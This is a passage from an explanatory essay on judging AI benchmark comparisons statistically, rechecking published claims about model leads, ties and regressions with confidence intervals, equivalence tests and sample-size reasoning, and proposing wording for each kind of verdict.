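Reused answers cause another problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether AI judges that give only a verdict are better for training story-writing models than judges that reason first. A separate AI judge then compared the resulting models. In eight matched comparisons, training with verdict-only judges produced the higher peak rating seven times, and five of the eight gaps had 95% intervals entirely above zero.

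Those intervals come from redrawing individual comparisons, and Raychev and colleagues state that the intervals don't account for stories and prompts that appear in more than one comparison. If each story appeared in 20 comparisons and the results had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect from the planning formula would make the standard errors 1.7 times as large, and at most two of the five gaps would remain significant. Redrawing whole prompts, with all their stories and comparisons, would be a better test.

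A different AI judge also compared stories from two of the eight settings. The verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%. The paper calls this result inconclusive, and it does leave open which side is better, but it is more informative about the size of the gap. The original judge measured peak gaps of 135 and 269 points in these settings, which would mean about 60 wins out of 80. The new judge's result is far below that, so much of the measured advantage seems to depend on the judge.

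## Published verdicts rechecked: small gaps called decisive, large gaps called noise

A few numbers are enough to recheck most published comparisons. If a paper reports a 95% interval for the gap, the standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.92. If it reports only the two scores and the number of questions, the shortcut for published scores gives an approximate standard error.

### Leads of about one point on 238 cases

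*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software behind a metro ticket machine. In one case, a passenger wants to cross San Francisco Bay while the rail tunnel is closed. The model looks up routes, fares and closures, then submits what the machine should display. A program checks up to fourteen aspects of the result, such as the fare, and the model's share of the available points is its "Tier 1" score. Hendriks fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits in a 2.6 GB file, and compared it with OpenAI's models on 238 cases held back from training.

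Hendriks writes that the small model "exceeds both GPT-5.6 tiers" and matches GPT-5.4, and calls the result "operationally decisive". The small model scored 91.32.

| Rival | Rival's score | Small model's lead | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.63 | 0.69 | −1.1 to 2.4 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.00 | 1.32 | −0.4 to 3.1 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 91.37 | −0.05 | −1.8 to 1.7 | 0.96 |

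Only the last interval comes from Hendriks. The others use its standard error of 0.89 points, so they are approximate. With a flat prior, the small model has about a 78% chance of being better than Luna and a 93% chance of being better than Sol. "Exceeds" is true of the measured scores, but the data don't settle either comparison. Hendriks also warns that differences below one point "should not be treated as meaningful", which includes the lead over Luna.

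"Decisive" refers to the comparison with GPT-5.4, where Hendriks claims parity, not a lead. The interval supports parity for an operator who can accept a loss of 2 points, but not for one who can accept only 1, since the small model could be 1.8 points behind. An equivalence test makes this kind of claim precise. The parity is also limited to Tier 1. On a broader score that includes an AI judge's marks, the small model trails GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points over all 955 cases, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.0.

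The gap at the top is even smaller on the broader score. Muse Glimmer 30B "leads the composite ranking" with 92.03, ahead of Qwen3.8-27B with 91.83. If the standard error is again about 0.9, the interval for that 0.2-point lead is roughly −1.6 to 2.0. Hendriks also chose the technical settings of the top three models by their scores on the same 238 cases, which inflates all three scores. We can't tell from these scores which of the three is best, and Hendriks says much the same when discussing limitations.

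A change in technical settings can shift a score by more than a gap of this size. When Hendriks reran Qwen3.5-27B on a newer version of the program that serves it, the score rose from 92.32 to 93.08, a bigger change than the small model's lead over Luna.

A larger gap in the same study would have misled even a careful reader. Under the settings that most of the models shared, Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.48 and the older Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.08. The standard error was about 1 point, so the 3.6-point gap was too large to attribute to chance. But the newer model writes longer reasoning, and it sometimes ran out of its output allowance before submitting an answer. It also fell into repetitive loops when it always had to choose the most probable word. With a larger allowance and the sampling settings that Qwen recommends for the newer model, the scores were 92.20 and 92.27. Most of the original gap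 therefore came from the settings rather than a difference in ability.

### Launch-day scores and a new leader

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown" on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law. Whether this result shows that it is the best model depends on the size of its lead. If the tasks are marked pass or fail, the shortcut requires a lead of about 7 points for models that score near 50%, or 5.5 points near 80%. A lead of 3 points, or about six tasks, would have an interval from roughly −4 to +10 points.

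The required gap is larger than 7 points for two reasons. Fourteen companies supplied about 15 tasks each, and tasks from the same company may favour the same model. If these tasks are as alike as SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same code repository, which had an intraclass correlation of about 0.04, the required gap rises to about 8.5 points. The leader is also the highest scorer among several models, so its score probably includes some luck.

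Kan and colleagues add that the new leader is bad at software engineering. The 206 tasks are split among eleven fields, so a typical field has about 19. With so few tasks, two models near 50% must differ by about 22 points for the gap to be significant. A weakness in one field could easily be that large, but a difference of two or three tasks would be very weak evidence of one.

On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. By the shortcut, this 6.9-point lead is significant if the test has more than about 170 tasks, or about 345 if the two models' results were unrelated. OpenAI also reported that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. That difference will matter more to many buyers than the difference in accuracy, and it is large enough that the number of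 tasks is less of a concern.

Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of that page and found that scores changed after publication, which is another reason, besides sampling error, to be careful with it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 87.8% on one benchmark at 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, 78% by 5:17 p.m., and 83% when the article appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%. If both sets of figures belong to the same benchmark, Fable was 4.8 points ahead, then 2.5 points behind, then level, all within about a day.

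If the test had more than about 110 questions, a rerun is unlikely to explain Fable's drop of nearly 10 points, because two independent runs of the same model would rarely differ by that much. A correction or a change of settings is more likely. A confidence interval calculated from the 2:23 figures would not have warned readers of this, because it doesn't account for corrections or changes of settings. Other changes were made between a draft and the published page, and OpenAI's spokesperson said of them that the company always verifies its evaluations before publication and that adjustments are normal.

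Readers can also compare the models by counting wins on the launch page. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, observed that Astra appeared to score higher than Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. A count of wins is weak evidence unless one model wins nearly every benchmark. If two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur on ten benchmarks about a third of the time. A split of at least nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time, but that calculation assumes that the company didn't choose the benchmarks after seeing the results. Astra's most striking score was 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but Willison noted that Fable 5 had no published result there to compare it with.

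### What "below chance" means with 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge research proposals in AI safety. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a strong preference, and a model has to pick the preferred proposal in each pair. A model guessing at random would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, or 5.2 percentage points.

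| Right out of 92 | Score | Two-sided p-value against coin tossing |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 39% | 0.05 |
| 38 | 41% | 0.12 |
| 46 | 50% | 1 |
| 55 | 60% | 0.08 |
| 56 | 61% | 0.05 |

The p-values for 36 and 56 are just under 0.05, so a score has to be at most 39% or at least 61% to differ significantly from chance. Baig and colleagues' August 2026 results range from about 41%, which they describe as no better than chance, to 60% for Claude Fable 5. Neither score differs significantly from chance. The scores of twenty models guessing independently at random would typically span 19 or 20 points from worst to best, and the observed span is 19. The results are therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 judges better than the other models, or better than chance.

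Any score under 50% is "below chance", including the 41% at the bottom of that range, but concluding that the model itself does worse than chance requires 36 or fewer correct answers out of 92. If someone tested three new models and singled out the lowest score, the limit would be roughly 34. Even these limits are a little too lenient, because a single proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 unrelated ones.

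A model that was truly below chance would be more interesting than one at chance, because it would be picking up on something experts care about and drawing the wrong conclusion. Reversing its choices would make it a useful judge. There is a hint of this in the August results. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% (about 51) of the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. That result is suggestive (p = 0.03), but 18 pairs are too few to settle the matter. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals for the same question pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it.

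The comparison with people has stronger support. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, 17 percentage points above Fable 5. If the two figures are independent, the gap has a standard error of 6.7 points, a 95% interval from about 4 to 30 points and a p-value of 0.01. Since Fable 5 was the best of many models, luck probably raised its score, so the true gap may be larger. The verdict that models perform worse than researchers is fair for these pairs, but they are pairs on which a researcher felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. People would agree less often on ordinary proposals.

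### A factor of 2.3 from eight tasks

A measured lead can also be large while its true size remains almost unknown. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan experiments in AI research. Each model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. The score is a multiplier on computing power, so a model that scores 2 reaches an expert's result with half the computation. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 20 models, and Sherburn reports that it "exceeds our expert baseline" with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

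Ratios are easier to analyse as logarithms, where "no difference" is zero. The logarithm of 2.3 is 0.83, and the published interval implies a standard error of 0.34. Dividing the first by the second gives a z-score of 2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.014.

However, the benchmark has only eight tasks. If the interval comes from resampling those tasks, it is too narrow, because a bootstrap of eight results understates the variation and the normal approximation ignores uncertainty in the standard error. Multiplying the standard error by √(8/7) and replacing 1.96 with 2.36, the t value for eight observations, gives an interval from 0.97 to 5.4 and raises the p-value to about 0.06.

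Opus 5.5 was selected as the best of 20 models, which favours it, although the older models had little chance of coming first. The baseline is the best of about three human attempts at each task, which favours the experts. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Opus 5.5 is probably better than this baseline (about 97% with a flat prior), but the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a fivefold one. A forecast of AI progress that uses the 2.3 estimate should include the whole interval.

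### A seven-point loss and a ten-point limit

Basedash, which sells data-analysis software, tests its chat assistant on questions about a sample database, and a language model grades the answers. A new model that cost 70% less than the current one scored 55.9%, compared with 63.1% for the current model, with three attempts per question. The company calculated that the smallest difference its benchmark could detect was about 10 points, and concluded that it "could not distinguish that regression from noise".

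This confuses planning a test with reading its result. At 80% power, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, but a measured gap needs to be only 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If Basedash assumed 80% power, its standard error was about 3.6 points, and the measured gap of 7.2 points was significant because it exceeded the threshold of 7.0. If the company meant the significance threshold instead, the standard error was 5.1 points and the p-value was 0.16. In either case, a loss of 7 points was far more likely than no loss, so dismissing the gap as noise would have been a mistake.

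Basedash then built a better analysis, which compares the two models question by question and groups questions that rely on the same data. A bootstrap resamples whole groups, then individual attempts within each question. The result was a loss of 7.3 points, with an interval from −14.6 to −0.2. The company calls this "a reliable regression" and didn't switch models.

The implied standard error is 3.7 points, so the p-value is 0.047 and the minimum detectable difference is still about 10 points. Pairing should have narrowed the interval, but grouping related questions would have widened it, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. "Reliable" is a strong word for an interval that ends 0.2 points from zero. With 10,000 redraws, changing the random seed moves that end by only about 0.1 points, but adding a few more groups of questions could move it much further.

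The cheaper model is probably worse, but the gap could be trivial or 14 points. Whether to keep the more expensive one depends on how much a point of accuracy is worth to the company.

Basedash made another model the default after it showed "no reliable change", cost 22% less than the current one, and had better results on how it worked through the questions. The choice may well have been right. But if the interval was as wide as in the other comparisons, about 7 points either way, the true change could still be a loss almost as large as the one that ruled out the cheaper model. When every interval containing zero counts as "no change", a worse model is more likely to pass a noisy test than a precise one.

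Basedash judged a new version of its assistant's instructions more carefully. The overall gain was 3.6 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +12.0 and an 89% "probability of superiority". The company didn't claim a reliable overall improvement. It released the change because the new version did better on the two weaknesses it had set out to fix: scores rose by 45 points on ambiguous questions and 22 points on questions where the user corrects the assistant. Those gains are more credible because Basedash chose the targets beforehand instead of picking the best two of many categories afterwards. They still need their own intervals, since a category may contain only a few questions.

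The review also found grading mistakes. For example, one correct answer failed in all 12 attempts by every model because it mentioned the name of a policy. A question that every model fails adds nothing to the gap between two models, so mistakes like this pull the measured gap towards zero without appearing to favour either model. Most of the changes Basedash releases are worth 1 to 3 points, which is below its detection limit of 10. Lowering that limit to 2 by adding questions alone would take about 25 times as many independent groups of questions.

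### A two-point gain, with and without the training cases

The metro benchmark also shows how a real improvement can look like noise. Fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's Tier 1 score by 1.97 points on the 238 held-back cases, with a paired interval from −0.17 to 4.16. On all 955 cases, the gain was 1.72 points, with an interval from 0.72 to 2.74, which excludes zero.

The larger set includes the 717 cases from which Hendriks generated the training data. The fine-tuned models learned from 600 worked solutions to these cases, so they had already seen good answers to most of them. Hendriks discloses this and treats the full set as a secondary check.

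Did the training cases inflate the gain? The published figures are enough to find out roughly. The gain on the full set is a weighted average of the gains on its two parts, so the gain on the 717 cases alone is

( 955 × 1.72 − 238 × 1.97 ) / 717 ≈ 1.64 points

The same subtraction works for the other comparisons, and for their intervals.

| Comparison | 238 held-back cases | All 955 cases | 717 training cases, recalculated |
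|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuned against original | +1.97 (−0.17 to 4.16) | +1.72 (0.72 to 2.74) | +1.64 (0.5 to 2.8) |
| 27B, fine-tuned against original | −0.94 (−2.26 to 0.39) | −1.09 (−1.82 to −0.38) | −1.14 (−2.0 to −0.3) |
| 4B fine-tuned against GPT-5.4 | −0.05 (−1.80 to 1.70) | +0.01 (−0.93 to 0.94) | +0.03 (−1.1 to 1.1) |

If the small model had memorised its training cases, it should have gained more on them than on the new ones, but it gained slightly less. The comparison shows no sign of memorisation, though it is too imprecise to rule out an effect of up to about 2 points.

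On the held-back cases alone, the 4B gain has a z-score of 1.8, a p-value of 0.07 and, with a flat prior, a 96% chance that the true gain is above zero. The gain is probably real but not established. The test was too weak to justify calling it noise. With 238 cases, a true gain of 2 points would be significant less than half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 570 cases. The training cases add some support, but less than the same number of new cases would.

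The 27B model's drop after fine-tuning is smaller but better supported. Having seen the answers could only help the fine-tuned version, so memorisation can't explain why it did worse. The fine-tuned version did worse on both parts of the data, and the full interval excludes zero.

These intervals leave out variation between training runs, which matters most for the largest gain in the study. Fine-tuning improved a 2-billion-parameter model by 7.03 points on average, but the three runs gained 2.6, 7.9 and 10.6 points, and Hendriks released the version that gained 2.6 for download. With three runs, a 95% interval for the recipe's average gain extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from about −3 to +17. All three runs improved, so the recipe probably helps a model of this size, but its average gain could be far from 7 points.

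### Forty-seven inconclusive comparisons

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, worded their results more cautiously than most. They developed a program that shortens the text given to a language model using grammatical rules, such as dropping function words and keeping names and negations. Existing methods use a language model to decide what to keep, which costs more. They tested whether a model could answer questions as well from text shortened by rules. This compares ways of preparing the input rather than models, but the statistics are the same.

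Ma and colleagues tested four levels of compression on four sets of 200 questions, and compared their program each time with the strongest of seven rivals. Of 56 comparisons, 47 were inconclusive after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, nine were significant losses, and none were significant wins. Many papers would have reported the 47 as ties, but Ma and colleagues write that "inconclusive outcomes establish neither a difference nor performance equivalence".

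Their caution is justified. By the shortcut, 200 questions with scores near 50% give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 10 points. A test like that can't show that two methods are within a few points of each other. The abstract is less careful than the analysis, describing performance as "similar" to that of recent methods. For the three sets of longer texts, these are the program's leads over the best of the seven rivals, in percentage points, when a model answers directly from the shortened text:

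| Question set | Text cut to 1/1.5 | 1/2.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Qasper) | +0.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.6 |
| Several documents (Multi-doc QA) | +2.5 | −3.1 | −3.5 | −7.1 |
| Chat histories (LongMemEval) | −3.1 | +0.5 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

All twelve comparisons were inconclusive, although the program trailed in nine and was 2.8 points behind on average across all twelve. Part of that deficit arises because the program was compared with the best of seven rivals, which is usually one that got lucky. If all eight methods were equally good and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best rival would lead the program by about 3.3 points on average. Several rivals were clearly weak, so the effect of this selection is smaller, but it could explain much of the 2.8 points. It less easily explains the two losses of more than 7 points at the strongest compression, which would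 have p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05 without a correction for multiple comparisons.

The count of 47 also leaves out an eighth rival, R2C, because Ma and colleagues had no matching question-by-question results for it. R2C was the strongest method on Multi-doc QA at the highest compression, scoring 56.7% against 43.0% for the rule-based program. Even if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated, that 13.7-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points and a p-value of 0.006. With typical overlap between them, the p-value falls to about 0.0001. The calculation is approximate, but the fair verdict for that setting is a loss for the program. "Inconclusive" is right at light compression, where the program was ahead on two of the three sets and behind by 3 points on the other.

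## Writing the verdict and choosing a model

"Inconclusive" is one of five verdicts that a comparison can support. The right one depends on where the confidence interval for the gap lies relative to zero and to the smallest difference that matters. Suppose a company wants a cheaper version of a model it already runs, and would accept any loss of accuracy under 2 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* tested such versions of Llama models, and its published counts and standard errors give these intervals:

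| Cheaper version | Questions | Loss in points (standard error) | 95% interval | Verdict with a 2-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights removed | 25,282 | 2.59 (0.29) | 2.0 to 3.2 | Worse by an amount that matters |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 25,282 | 1.73 (0.22) | 1.3 to 2.2 | Worse, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| 8-bit cache of the text so far | 25,282 | 0.79 (0.19) | 0.4 to 1.2 | Worse by a trivial amount |
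| Weights and calculations in 8 bits | 25,282 | −0.04 (0.19) | −0.4 to 0.3 | Equivalent |
| The same 8-bit version, on one benchmark only | 541 | 0.92 (1.42) | −1.9 to 3.7 | Undecided |

(The first interval starts at 2.02, so that verdict is a narrow one.)

The 4-bit version is almost certainly worse, because its interval excludes zero. But the loss could be 1.3 points, which the company would accept, or 2.2, which it would not. Knowing that the version is significantly worse therefore isn't enough to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

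Showing that a gap is large enough to matter takes far more data than showing that it exists. If the true gap is 3 points and the threshold for mattering is 2, the test has to detect the 1-point difference between them, which takes about nine times as many questions as showing that the gap is above zero.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equal, so it can reject equality but can't confirm it. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true gap is at least as large as some threshold m in one direction or the other. It consists of two one-sided tests:

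z₁ = (gap + m) / SE

z₂ = (m − gap) / SE

The models are equivalent within m points if both z-scores exceed 1.645, the 5% cutoff for a one-sided test. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the gap, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, lies between −m and m. The true gap can't be both above m and below −m, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

Suppose two comparisons both measure a gap of 0.5 points, and the threshold is 2. In the first, the 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8. The standard error is 0.79, the z-scores against the limits of −2 and 2 are 3.2 and 1.9, and the models are equivalent within 2 points. In the second, the interval runs from −4 to 5. The standard error is 2.7, the z-scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the result shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The ordinary p-values are 0.53 for the first comparison and 0.85 for the second, so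 the p-value is higher for the inconclusive comparison than for the one that shows equivalence.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* uses a stricter version that requires the whole 95% interval to lie within the threshold, which lowers the risk of a false claim to 2.5%.

A buyer who wants to save money usually cares only whether the cheaper option is too much worse. A non-inferiority test checks whether it could be worse by m or more, and ignores how much better it might be. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compared compressed coding models on a laptop. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 366 of 542 tasks. A more heavily compressed 7-billion-parameter model solved 363 and used twice the energy per solved task. The smaller model's lead was 0.55 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to 3.5. If m is 3 points, the smaller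 model is non-inferior. It fails an equivalence test only because it might be more than 3 points better.

With a threshold of 2 points instead of 3, the smaller model would fail. Patodiya discloses choosing the 3-point threshold after seeing the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, set its threshold at 2 points in advance, but advises a smaller one for users for whom a wrong action is much worse than a human review. It also notes that 2 points is the smallest threshold its paired comparisons could meet, so a user who can't tolerate a 2-point loss needs a longer test.

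A generous threshold makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used 10 points, to match the width of its difficulty bands. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, and the paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Both can be true, but many buyers would care about 4.8 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest threshold at which the equivalence test would pass, so readers can apply their own limit. This threshold is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 1.8 points and 5 points for the two comparisons with a 0.5-point gap.

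### How often compressed and updated models pass

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. With a threshold of 2 points, 7% of the comparisons showed equivalence, 23% showed a significant difference, and about 71% showed neither. The published counts imply that 11 comparisons showed both equivalence and a significant difference, which is the "trivial amount" verdict.

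Even identical scores don't show that two models are equivalent. In one comparison on 198 questions, compressing a model turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. The score gap is zero, but its 90% interval extends about 7 points either way. About a third of the results also changed, which could matter to someone who relies on the model for particular tasks. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the models got different questions right.

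The number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on the share that are discordant:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × discordant share / m²

This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282 and gets 1,855 questions for a 2-point threshold and the median discordant share of 12%. But the test can fail if the measured gap is too far from zero in either direction, so with 1,855 questions it would pass only about 60% of the time. Using 1.282 raises the requirement to about 2,570. If the true gap is 1 point, the test needs about 7,400 questions, because the gap is only 1 point from the threshold.

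A harder test does not necessarily need more questions. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, needs about 1,040, while the easier MMLU needs about 3,000. Compression typically changed the result on 5% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU questions.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None set a threshold in advance, and none released the question-by-question results behind the claim. The claims could still be true, and 10 of the 11 with enough information to assess had enough questions by Singh's somewhat lenient formula.

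Updates to a model can change its behaviour more than compression does. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether AI essay graders stayed equivalent across five version updates, using a standard measure of agreement between graders where 1 is perfect. None of the updates passed. Agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 between 4.5 and 4.6. For a Llama update, the interval ran from −0.013 to 0.030, so that case is undecided. All five updates also changed how harshly the model graded.

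### Choosing when the result is undecided

A buyer has to pick a model even when the comparison is undecided. If the two models cost the same and switching is free, the higher scorer is the better bet, even if its lead isn't statistically significant, unless the buyer has some other reason to think the lower scorer is better.

Suppose a new model leads the current one by 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The z-score is 1 and the p-value is 0.32. With a flat prior, the new model has an 84% chance of being better, and the expected gain from switching is the measured 2 points.

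A sceptical buyer might expect most new models to be about as good as the old one. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, then

expected gain = gap × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

With τ = 2, the expected gain is 2 × 4/8, or 1 point. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the new model has a 76% chance of being better. Switching is still the better choice if it is free. But if retesting prompts and retraining staff cost as much as 1 point of accuracy is worth, switching has no expected net benefit, even though the new model is probably better.

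The same figures can be used to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. A buyer who knew the true gap would switch only when it exceeded the cost of switching. At the break-even point, knowing the gap is worth about 0.56 points on average (0.4 times the remaining standard deviation), or about $280 a month at the earlier assistant example's value of $500 a month per point of accuracy. If switching is free, it is worth only 0.2 points, or $100 a month, because the buyer would usually make the same choice without knowing the gap.

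Patodiya advises letting another consideration, such as energy use, decide when a lead is unresolved. That works when one model solves 366 tasks and the other 363. It works less well for another pair in the same study, which solved 388 and 367 tasks. Patodiya labels this lead unresolved because its p-value of 0.024 isn't significant after correcting for all 276 possible pairs. But a developer choosing between just these two models doesn't need that correction, and shouldn't treat an expected gain of nearly 4 points as zero. The developer has to weigh that gain against the 85% more energy the larger model uses per solved task.

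### What to report

Miller proposes a format that gives readers most of what they need. This version combines two of Miller's tables, which compare two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (paired standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
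| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 in 250 groups | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

(Miller's opening table misprints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%. The gap of 3.1 points fits 86.7%.)

Readers can use the correlation to check the other numbers. On HumanEval, the two scores, the question count and a correlation of 0.64 imply a paired standard error of about 2.4, not the reported 2.1. The comparison is undecided with either value.

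With a 2-point threshold, Galleon is better on MATH, but perhaps not by enough to matter. With a flat prior, Dreadnought has about a 93% chance of being better on HumanEval and 94% on MGSM. Miller calls these two differences indistinguishable from noise, which is too dismissive for a buyer. A company that needs maths help in several languages should choose Dreadnought if the price is the same.

Singh would add the threshold, the number of questions the test needed, the share of questions that changed in each direction, and the question-by-question results. For example, two ways of compressing a Qwen model to 4 bits scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 maths problems. 9.1% of the results were right only with the first method and 8.5% only with the second. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.3 to 2.2 points, so it is unclear whether the methods are equivalent within 2 points. The report should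 also state whether the claim covers two particular models or the methods that produced them. Both methods use a random sample of text to guide the compression, and changing that sample reversed which method scored higher in five of Singh's eight comparisons.

For votes, the report should give the number of votes, how ties were counted, the gap in Elo points with its interval, and the win rate. In the mid-November Arena table, the first model's 15-point lead over the third has an interval of about 3 to 27 points, which means a win rate between 50.5% and 53.8%. If a buyer would pay more only for a win rate of at least 55%, equivalent to a lead of 35 Elo points, this lead is real but too small to justify a higher price.

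### Drawing the uncertainty

Error bars mislead readers who don't know what the bars represent. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI companies mostly draw bars of one standard error each way, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true score only about 68% of the time. If two of these bars just touch, and the errors are equal and independent, the p-value is 0.16, compared with 0.006 for two 95% intervals. Readers who judge by overlap will therefore see too many differences with standard-error bars and too few with 95% intervals.

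Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably with edges that fade out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher in 2014, people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars and violin plots (shapes that are widest at the most likely values) than from ordinary bar charts with error bars. A hard edge encourages readers to treat every value inside the interval as possible and every value outside it as impossible.

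All of these charts plot each score separately, so they can't show what pairing adds. For two models, a clearer chart shows the interval for the gap between their scores, with a line at zero and a shaded band from −2 to 2 points. Readers can then see the verdict from where the interval lies.

### Wording for each verdict

"On par" and "comparable" are poor descriptions of an undecided result, because readers take them to mean equivalent. Ma and colleagues write "statistically inconclusive" instead. These sentences describe the five Llama results and state the threshold where the verdict depends on it:

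| Verdict | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Better by an amount that matters | "The original model scores 2.6 points higher than the pruned one (95% interval 2.0 to 3.2), which is more than the 2 points we can accept." |
| Better, but perhaps not by enough to matter | "The original scores higher than the 4-bit version, but the lead of 1.7 points (1.3 to 2.2) may or may not exceed our 2-point limit." |
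| Better by a trivial amount | "The original scores 0.8 points higher than the version with an 8-bit cache (0.4 to 1.2), which is too little to affect our choice." |
| Equivalent | "The 8-bit version and the original are equivalent within 2 points (90% interval for the loss −0.4 to 0.3)." |
| Undecided | "On 541 questions the 8-bit version scored 0.9 points lower (95% interval from 3.7 lower to 1.9 higher), so this test can't tell us whether it is worse, better or equivalent within 2 points." |
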